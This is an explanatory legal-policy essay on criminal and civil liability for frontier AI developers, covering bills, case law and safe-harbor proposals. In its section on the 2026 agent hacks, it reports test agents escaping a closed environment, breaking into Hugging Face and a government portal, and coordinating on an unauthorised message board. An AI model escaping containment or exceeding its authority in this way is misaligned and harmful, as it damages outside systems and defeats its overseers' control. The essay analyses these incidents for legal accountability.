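The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, rather than require developers to apply for permits. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Ignoring a final order for its full term could lead to $900 million in penalties, far more than under California's SB 53.

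Under this approach nobody has to apply for a permit, so developers aren't penalized for asking, but the Secretary has to learn of the danger some other way. The bill would require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside reviewers, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also forbid material misrepresentations in the reviewers' reports. The government would therefore depend heavily on what developers showed the reviewers, and a false statement to a reviewer could do as much damage as one in a permit application.

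### Prior restraint and vague criteria

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's 2024 act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that requires official permission before someone speaks or publishes, and American courts are very suspicious of such rules. Mowshowitz replies that Cato's analysts object so strongly to so many bills that readers cannot tell which ones a court would strike down. His reply does not address whether the act is constitutional, though it may be a fair complaint about Cato.

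Whether a permit requirement violates the First Amendment depends on what the permit covers. A permit to run a training cluster or sell access to a model resembles the permits that drug makers and airlines need to operate. A permit to publish a model's weights is closer to a permit to publish a book. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights for ideas, so a court might treat them differently, but this is uncertain.

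If the First Amendment does apply, the permit procedure will matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt court review of a refusal. The Center's act set a 60-day deadline but required the developer to show that its model was safe, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary.

The Center's criteria were also vague. Officials would have scored an applicant's reputation and its willingness to carry out its plans, and Mowshowitz feared that a government could use these criteria to refuse a permit to Elon Musk or to newcomers. He wanted more fixed requirements, though he conceded that companies can get around fixed rules. New York's bill has the same weakness, because it would let an official refuse a licence over an applicant's "character and general fitness".

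Vague criteria also make lying harder to prove. A prosecutor can show that a developer misreported a test score, but can hardly show that it lied about its good reputation. A permit form that asks for specific facts, such as every test a company ran and its result, would be fairer to applicants and easier to enforce.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, objected more to the agency's power to write its own rules. He called the act the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. One clause let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected if it changed a single threshold by 20 percent. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a trick and wanted it removed. The prison terms make the clause more serious, since a change in the agency's rules could turn lawful work into a felony.

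Chilson also attacked the act's emergency powers. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that those powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval, not six as Chilson had written. According to Mowshowitz, an emergency with that approval could last up to a year before Congress had to agree to extend it.

### Engineers, executives and the cost of honesty

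Long prison terms could frighten engineers away from safety work, especially recording bad results. Mowshowitz guesses that they would not, because the act's felonies require knowledge or open defiance. He accepts that an engineer who disregarded a permit condition might not deserve ten years. He hopes prosecutors would pursue the people higher up, but Davis-Besse gives little reason to expect that.

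A legislature could write executives' responsibility into the statute. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison. If an AI permit application required the same certification, a chief executive would have a personal reason to ask what the tests had found. An engineer who reported a bad result and was overruled would have a record of who made the decision.

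The law should also make it safe to correct a mistake. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report it to NASA within ten days and there was no crime or accident. A permit agency could similarly promise not to prosecute a developer that corrected its application before anyone else discovered the error.

Even well-designed penalties may fail to deter lying if telling the truth costs a developer too much. If a permit were worth $2 billion to a developer, and disclosing a bad test result created a 50 percent chance of refusal, disclosure would cost the developer $1 billion on average. If the developer expected the agency to catch only one lie in five, a fine would have to exceed $5 billion to make lying unprofitable. If the agency instead responded to such results by requiring $200 million of safeguards, a fine of just over $1 billion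 would be enough. An agency that wants truthful applications should therefore refuse permits only for models that no affordable safeguard can make acceptable.

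## When should harm done by an AI system be a crime?

A developer that lies to get a permit commits a crime before its model hurts anyone. It is harder to prosecute a developer for the harm itself, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. In several hacking incidents in 2026, no person had decided to break into anything.

### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, ranks four mental states from the most to the least blameworthy. Many U.S. states have adopted some version of them.

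| Mental state | Meaning | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants the harm to happen | An executive releases the model so that someone will attack hospitals |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that it will happen | She learns that a customer is about to attack and leaves his account open |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk | She understands the danger from the test report and releases the model without safeguards |
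| Criminal negligence | She fails to notice a risk that she should have noticed | She never asks what the tests found |

Recklessness and criminal negligence also require a gross departure from how a sensible person would behave, so a company could lose a negligence suit even though its executive had committed no crime. Under the Code, killing someone recklessly is manslaughter, or murder if the killer showed extreme indifference to human life. Killing someone through criminal negligence is a lesser offence than manslaughter.

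Prosecutors have used such rules after disasters that nobody intended. In 1942 a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of them trapped by locked or blocked exits. The owner, Barnett Welansky, had not started the fire and was in hospital that night. A jury still convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944) because he had recklessly disregarded his customers' safety.

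Executives cannot always escape criminal liability by avoiding the facts, because courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that something is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. An executive who cancelled a test because she expected a bad result might meet this standard, but one who never thought of testing would not.

None of these categories fits a model, because criminal law applies to people and companies. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. The prosecutor has to show that a person had a guilty mind, even though that person may not have intended the harm or known about it.

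### The agent hacks of 2026

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several of its models in early July 2026. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards and put the models in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a piece of third-party software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took about 17,000 actions there in less than two days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

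LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that OpenAI has since admitted its agents also broke into a non-public Medicare portal belonging to the Australian government. Information Age reported in November that the breach happened in June but the government did not hear of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

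Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed its own tests. Its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

The states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and California's attorney general opened an inquiry on September 30. Nobody had filed criminal charges by October 13, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

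Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him and points out that no human at OpenAI or Anthropic had directed or even suggested the attacks. A prosecutor would therefore have to look for intent among the people who set up the test, rather than in an employee who carried out the attacks.

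### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It contains several offences, and the mental state differs from one to another:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
- accessing a computer without authorisation, knowingly and with intent to defraud;
- knowingly sending code or commands and intentionally causing damage;
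- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

The last offence looks the most promising. Cohen and colleagues, who advise companies facing criminal investigations, argue that a developer could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it with some internet connection. But the offence covers reckless damage only if the access was intentional, and OpenAI's staff apparently intended their agents to attack targets inside the test, not Hugging Face.

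Johnson reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not use this law, as it now stands, to bring a charge.

The best-known precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), helps prosecutors less than it seems to. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to do the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the program spread without further instructions. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there, while OpenAI could say it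 had tried to keep its agents out of other people's computers.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, replies that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance. He told Johnson that after two or three, developers know what their models can do. This is a strong argument that a later incident would be reckless, but it is weaker as proof of intent, since a person who knows that a dog sometimes escapes does not intend each escape. The Medicare breach came before the attack on Hugging Face, but it could be evidence of what OpenAI knew in July only if somebody at the company had discovered it by then.

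A federal appeals court touched on the question in August, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for its users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer under the hacking law. Identifying that person can be difficult. The user is an obvious candidate when an agent makes a purchase, but in OpenAI's case nobody outside the company had sent the agents anywhere.

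In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, including AI agents. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors spend time on, but it cannot remove a statute's intent requirement. Techdirt quotes a suggestion that prosecutors would have an easier case if an attack disrupted critical infrastructure, and that they might be keener to charge a Chinese developer. Greater damage would give prosecutors more reason to bring a case, but the required intent would still be missing.

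The criminal in the hospital case does not raise this problem, because he meant to break in. Federal law allows a life sentence for someone who intentionally damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The developer would not automatically be his accomplice. An accomplice to a federal crime must intend to help it happen, and selling a useful tool to the public does not show that intent.

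### Convicting a company through its employees

A company has no mind either, so American courts attribute its employees' state of mind to it. Under *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be quite junior, and courts have convicted companies whose employees disobeyed instructions.

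The rule is hard to apply to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that in tort law an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI model cannot currently commit a tort, and for the same reason it cannot commit a crime for which its developer could be held liable. A legislature could change this by treating agents as employees, but then a developer might be guilty of its agent's crimes even if it had taken every precaution.

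Knowledge can also be scattered across a company. Suppose a tester knows that the model can disable a hospital network, and a product manager knows that the filter meant to block such requests often fails. Neither has heard what the other knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, so a court might treat the company as knowing both facts.

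It is harder to convict a company by adding up its employees' careless acts. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a nursing home resident died after leaving the building in her wheelchair and falling down the front steps. An order for her security bracelet was missing from a treatment list. Massachusetts's highest court held that prosecutors could not convict the company of manslaughter by combining several employees' mistakes if no single employee had been reckless.

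Other countries have dealt with this gap by statute. In Britain, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior managers' decisions were a substantial part of the breach. Australian federal law lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Either approach would work better for prosecuting a frontier developer than searching for one guilty employee, because a release usually depends on many people's work.

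### When an officer is guilty of failing to prevent an offence

Executives are ordinarily guilty of their company's crime only if they took part in it, ordered it or helped it along. The main exception concerns laws that protect public health. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. He had told subordinates to deal with the problem. The Court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless.

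Park paid a fine of $250. More recently, two executives of an egg company each received three months in jail after its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. They pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew about the contamination, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

This doctrine applies only when the company has broken a rule. Food law forbids selling contaminated food regardless of the seller's state of mind, but no comparable federal law forbids releasing a dangerous model. Congress could write one, for example by making it an offence to release a frontier model without specified tests and holding liable any officer who had the power to stop the release. Low penalties would suit such an offence, because long sentences for an executive who knew nothing of the violation would be hard to justify, and courts might not accept them.

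Mine safety law shows how detailed rules can make it easier to prosecute executives. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men in 2010. A jury later acquitted Don Blankenship, the mining company's chief executive, of three felonies but convicted him of conspiring to wilfully break safety standards. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had caused the explosion. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison.

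### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the federal hacking law so that prosecutors don't have to prove that a person intended each intrusion. Hawley's office announced their bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on October 1, 2026. Graham described the bill as already introduced, but LaCasse reported a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Either way, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

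According to Mills, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) adds that the liability would be both civil and criminal, and that the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could prosecute. They could also charge attempts and conspiracies. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley says that the law's criminal penalties for hacking would apply to AI companies. Those penalties are now up to five years in prison for recklessly causing serious damage and up to ten for causing it intentionally, even for a first offence. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail.

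It is unclear whose recklessness the operator's offence requires. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a jury would have to decide whether software had consciously disregarded a risk. If it describes the operator, the offence is an ordinary one. The accounts also differ on what the operator must know. In Mills's version, knowingly running the agent seems to be enough. In 葉's, the operator must know that the agent will cause the damage, which would excuse nearly every company whose agent behaved unexpectedly. The final wording should settle both points.

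The developer's offence raises a larger problem, because it may require only negligence. A person who merely "had reason to know" of a danger and failed to take reasonable precautions is negligent, whereas Hawley spoke at the hearing of products that companies make "in a reckless kind of way". If the same test governs both lawsuits and prosecutions, a company could commit a crime through the kind of carelessness that normally leads only to damages. By comparison, the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children that cleared a Senate committee in April, requires knowledge or reckless disregard, according to the law firm Covington.

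Negligence can be a fair basis for a minor offence. The Clean Water Act punishes a negligent discharge of pollution with up to a year in prison and a knowing one with up to three. The Hawley–Murphy bill could similarly keep "had reason to know" as the standard for civil claims and misdemeanors but require recklessness for a felony.

Ohm instead suggested to the senators that people be allowed to sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent attacks them, with strict liability for deaths and serious injuries. This would help victims without requiring them to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, but even if an executive knew of the danger, the only penalty would be the damages her company paid.

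### Florida's proposal to treat developers as accomplices

Florida's suit against OpenAI is a civil case, so it cannot itself lead to a conviction. But in September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed applying Florida's law on aiding and abetting to the companies that develop and deploy autonomous systems, Forkast reports. Responsibility would depend on who had practical control, and a guilty company could face dissolution.

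Aiding and abetting normally means helping another person commit a crime. It fits cases where a user commits fraud with a model's help, if the developer intended to assist the user, which will be rare. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems on its own, there may be no criminal for the developer to have helped. To cover such cases, Florida would need a new offence that states what the developer must do and know, and accomplice law would then add little.

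Dissolution is also a strange penalty for a company that millions of people rely on. Its models and staff would probably pass to a competitor, while the executives who made the decision could start again elsewhere. The threat could still frighten investors, and a court might find dissolution useful against a small company that existed mainly to commit crimes.

### Banning superintelligence outright

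The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI itself, along with any system that has certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

Under this approach, a prosecutor would have to show what kind of system the developer built, much as a prosecutor in a weapons case shows what kind of gun the defendant owned. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone foresaw a particular disaster.

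What the bill bans then depends almost entirely on its definitions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The objection is strong wherever a list of precursors includes abilities that existing models already have to some degree. According to LaCasse, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wants AI companies to slow down, testified that AI already writes almost all the code the leading developers rely on. A ban on AI that helps to build better AI could therefore cover these developers' everyday work unless it set a clear threshold.

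Supporters might answer that a pause is meant to stop some present-day work. Even so, criminal statutes must give fair warning of what they forbid, and American courts strike down those that are too vague. A ban that named an ability, a test for it and a score would be easier to obey and enforce. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

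### What prison adds to a fine

The case for prison is strongest when a company cannot pay for the harm it might do, or can pay so easily that paying would not change its behavior. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected equipment started a wildfire, but prosecutors charged no individual. The fine was about $3.5 million, close to the legal maximum but tiny for a company that had agreed to pay wildfire victims $13.5 billion.

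A larger fine would have fallen mainly on PG&E's shareholders and customers. Prison affects the person who makes the decision. Her company may be able to pay her legal bills and sometimes her fine, but she has to serve a prison sentence herself. She may also care more about prison than about damages her company will pay years later, after she has left.

Even so, prison may deter less than its severity suggests. Suppose an executive believes that releasing an AI system carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that if one occurred, she would have a 50 percent chance of receiving a ten-year sentence. Her expected sentence is about 18 days. If reckless release were a crime even when no catastrophe followed, with a one-year sentence and a 20 percent chance of conviction, her expected sentence for that crime would be 73 days. Research on ordinary crime also suggests that the likelihood of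 punishment deters people more than its length.

This favours an offence that does not require a death. Many states already punish reckless endangerment, which means consciously exposing someone to an unjustified risk of death or serious injury. A version for frontier models could cover near misses, and prosecutors would not have to trace a particular death to a particular decision. They would still need to find out about the release and prove the risk, which is difficult when nothing has gone wrong.

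Prison, like damages, does little to deter an executive who sincerely believes her model is safe. If she honestly overlooked the risk, she was not reckless. A criminal negligence law would cover her, but only after a disaster, and she might not have considered the threat of prosecution beforehand.

### Overcaution, scapegoats and silence

An executive who risks prison but receives only a small share of a model's benefits may refuse releases that the public would want. Several Republican senators at the hearing worried that regulation would make the United States fall behind China. A recklessness standard partly addresses the problem of excessive caution, because it covers only unjustified risks, and a model's benefits can help justify a risk. The executive may still fear that a jury looking at sixty deaths will think the danger was more obvious than it was. The rule is therefore less likely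 to deter worthwhile releases if developers can learn in advance which tests and safeguards the law expects.

Scapegoating has already happened in a case involving AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised both Uber's poor safety culture and the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company, but they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

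Something similar happened after the explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers in 2010. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion, but prosecutors charged only two people over the deaths, both supervisors on the rig. The government later dropped the manslaughter charges against them. Junior staff are easier to convict because they touched the equipment, while a senior manager's influence may consist of setting a budget or a deadline. A law that applied only to officers with the power to stop an AI system's release would direct prosecutors towards senior managers.

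Fear of prosecution can also stop people from making reports that would prevent the next accident. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017 and admitted it immediately. The patient died, and a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. Nurses' organisations warned that others would hide their mistakes. An AI engineer who discovers that an agent has escaped might stay silent for the same reason, and the company would lose the hours in which it could still stop the agent.

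Supporters of criminal liability can reply that Vaught's conviction was for negligence, and that an engineer who makes an honest mistake isn't reckless. They can add that the law can make silence riskier than candour by punishing concealment and protecting prompt reporting. Neither reply will fully reassure an engineer who knows that prosecutors will decide whether her mistake was honest. A statute that barred the use of her own report as evidence against her would reassure her more.

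### Was the developer in the hospital case reckless?

The test report would be central to a prosecution because it shows that somebody knew the model was good at hacking, but it might not be enough. A prosecutor would also have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person who approved the release understood the danger to others and ignored it without a good reason, and the same files could help either side.

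| Internal document | How it could prove recklessness | How it could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The test report | The executive read it and discussed the risk to hospitals | The hacking ability appeared only in an artificial test |
| Engineers' warnings | She dismissed them without an answer | She had the flaws repaired and tested again |
| Plans for safeguards | She rejected a workable plan to save a few weeks | Tests showed that the safeguards stopped nearly all such attacks |
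| The release decision | It mentions revenue and rivals but no danger to outsiders | It weighs that danger against the help the model gives to defenders |
| Monitoring records | Nobody acted on alerts about similar attacks | Staff quickly closed suspicious accounts |

The most damaging evidence would be a message in which the executive plainly accepts the risk, for instance by writing that an attack on a hospital is likely but that a competitor will release first. An order to soften the report or stop further tests would be nearly as damaging. Careful evidence that several public models could already carry out the same attack would help the defence, because it would suggest that the release added little danger.

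Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and the risks considered, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The advice is sound, but such a document also proves that the company knew about the risk, so it helps only if the reasoning is good and the company acted on it. A memo that lawyers wrote after the decision, or one that lists a danger but no response to it, could help to convict the person who signed it.

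Jurors may never see some of a company's internal documents. In 1980 Ford stood trial in Indiana for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The judge excluded many of the internal documents the prosecutor wanted to use, and the jury acquitted the company. Prosecutors usually can't use lawyers' confidential advice either. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, far more than for most of the offences the records might have proved.

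The defence would also argue that the hacker, not the developer, killed the patients. Prosecutors have recently overcome a similar argument. In 2024 two Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son shot four people dead at his school. They had bought him a gun, and on the morning of the attack the school had shown them a violent drawing of his. But the Crumbleys had warnings about a particular boy, whereas the developer knew only that some customer might misuse its model. The two cases would be much more alike if the developer's staff had warned it that a specific account was probing hospital networks.

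## What should protect a developer from being sued?

A developer whose executives have committed no crime can still face lawsuits from victims and state governments. Legislatures can limit those suits in two main ways. A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions, such as publishing its test results. Preemption overrides state law with federal law and can protect a company regardless of what it did.

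### The shield that OpenAI supported

Illinois's SB 3444 is the clearest recent example of a safe harbor. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", such as a disaster that kills or seriously injures 100 people, if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also need to have published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model, and to have published a report on its safety tests at release. The bill would cover OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, among others, according to Quartz (2026).

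OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In testimony that Tech Newsday quotes, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI also warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework.

Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the company's Cesar Fernandez calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

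Law professors Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil also criticised SB 3444. Lior told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when its activity is highly dangerous, so the bill set the bar "very low". She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which no court has yet applied to a frontier model. Compared with negligence, the more likely rule today, the bill would remove fewer claims, only those in which a developer was careless but not reckless. Those claims probably include most of the suits victims could win. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection from claims over extreme events in return for very little.

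Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. The Illinois General Assembly extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then returned it to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a vote. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027. In July the governor signed SB 315 instead. He said it made Illinois a national leader in "setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). SB 315 requires safety documents but does not offer immunity in exchange.

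### Meeting the letter of the rule

SB 3444 would let a developer qualify for protection with documents of little value. The safety protocol would need to contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards. The developer would also have to state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, but it could comply by writing that none will. It could redact whatever it considered necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information, and it would not have to show the unredacted version to any official.

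Several other clauses weaken the bargain further:

- The developer must follow its protocol "prior to the release". Read literally, a company that stopped watching for misuse the day after release would keep its protection.
- A new model needs no protocol or report of its own if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it has already evaluated. A company that underestimated its new model's abilities could therefore qualify through the old one's paperwork.
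- A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety code for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill does not require a good result in those evaluations.
- Lying to the attorney general about a federal agreement would violate the act, but the act sets no penalty for violations.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. A legislature could require the developer to keep following its protocol after release and to send officials an unredacted copy, and could withdraw the protection from a developer that lied. Making the protocol itself demanding is harder, because the developer writes it.

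### What the hospital families would have to prove

The bill's protection for developers covers only certain kinds of critical harm. The model must have helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it must have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A hacking attack that a criminal directed step by step would fit neither description.

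The hospital attack would also reach the bill's threshold only if enough survivors were seriously injured. The table assumes that 45 were.

| What happened | Is the developer protected? | What the families must prove about its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal chose each target and supervised each step | Probably not | Negligence |
| He gave one instruction and the model did the rest | Yes, if its documents meet the conditions | Recklessness or intent |
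| The model worked alone, and the developer had ignored its protocol before release | No | Negligence |
| The model worked alone, and the developer ignored alerts after release | Possibly | Recklessness or intent, if a court reads the bill literally |

The bill does not specify who has the burden of proof. Courts often require a defendant claiming an exemption to show that it qualifies, so the developer might have to prove that it followed its protocol. The families would still have to prove causation, and the test report alone might not prove recklessness.

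Under the bill, a developer that took the $200 million precaution from the earlier example would owe nothing. If it skipped the precaution, it would pay only if a jury found it reckless. With expected harm of $500 million, the precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if the developer thought the chance of such a finding after a disaster was above 40 percent. A developer that thought its paperwork made a finding of recklessness unlikely would skip the precaution.

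### The RISE Act

A federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, covers fewer uses. Introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, it would protect developers from civil claims over a model's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities and limits, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals how the model is known to fail, and keep this information up to date. A developer that engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct would lose the protection. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

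The idea resembles a rule in drug cases that usually lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. A doctor can check a drug's dose against a patient's records, and the patient can sue a doctor who carelessly fails to do so. Likewise, the developer gets protection, the professional gets the information needed to use the tool safely, and someone is still liable for careless mistakes.

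The arrangement fails when the professional could not reasonably have caught the error. A model might recommend a subtly dangerous drug combination to hundreds of doctors, each of whom checks it against the usual references and finds nothing wrong. Because the doctors were not careless, their patients would lose malpractice suits, and the act would protect the developer. No individual doctor would see the pattern, although the developer might.

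Disclosure can also become a formality. A long document that lists every imaginable error would help doctors very little. The law could instead require developers to publish error rates for particular tasks, which hospitals could compare across models.

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the hospital case, because a criminal is not a professional serving a client.

### Certification in return for immunity

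Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance would base protection on a certificate instead of the developer's own paperwork. A government would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers that opted in and passed would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. A certifier could revoke the certificate of a developer that stopped meeting its standards.

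Ball's bargain protects developers in almost the opposite cases from SB 3444. If a criminal directed the hospital attack, Ball's bargain would block the families' suit against a certified developer, but SB 3444 would allow it. If a model escaped and attacked hospitals on its own, Ball's bargain would leave the developer liable, but SB 3444 could protect it. Ball's approach is easier to defend, because a customer's crime may be outside the developer's control, while keeping a model contained is the developer's job.

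Private certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature and hire specialists whom a government could not afford. But developers would pay the certifiers, and a lenient one would attract customers. If a strict certifier required the $200 million precaution while a lax one accepted $20 million of tests, and both certificates gave the same immunity, a developer would save $180 million by choosing the lax one. To discourage this, Ball would let the government revoke a careless certifier's licence, which would also end the protection of the companies it had certified. However, the government might not discover that a certifier was careless until after a disaster.

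European medical regulation has had a serious failure of this kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone and hid the evidence from inspectors. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French authorities stopped sales in 2010. A Paris appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

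Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a similar suit would fail. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed reviewers, but would give immunity only to the reviewers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a reviewer only over a death or serious injury, and only with "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. A reviewer that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The hospitals could not recover any of their $900 million from the reviewer.

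Immunity could make qualified organisations willing to review models, since one failed review might otherwise bankrupt them. Under the bill, a reviewer can still lose its licence if the models it approved prove too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Officials can also order an extra assessment to check its findings. But developers would choose their own reviewers, and a reviewer may fear losing future work less than paying damages for sixty deaths. Having an agency assign reviewers would remove much of their incentive to be lenient.

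The standard that reviewers would apply also lets developers skip precautions that are worth their cost. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $2 billion of expected benefits and the $500 million of expected harm in the earlier example would pass without the $200 million precaution, even though the precaution would prevent $250 million of expected harm. A careful developer would take every precaution worth its cost, even if the model would be beneficial overall without it. This difference would matter a great deal if Congress later gave immunity to developers that passed the review.

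### When federal law blocks a state suit

Most tort law is state law, so a federal statute that overrides state law can stop victims from suing even if it never mentions lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst during a heart procedure. Federal officials had approved that catheter, and the statute on medical devices forbade states to add different "requirements". The Supreme Court held that the duties behind an ordinary tort suit counted as requirements, and it dismissed the patient's claims.

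A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician keep damages from a drug company after she lost part of an arm because of an injection. Officials had approved the drug's label, but that didn't block her suit because the law on drugs had no comparable clause. The wording of the statute can therefore matter more than how carefully the government checked the product.

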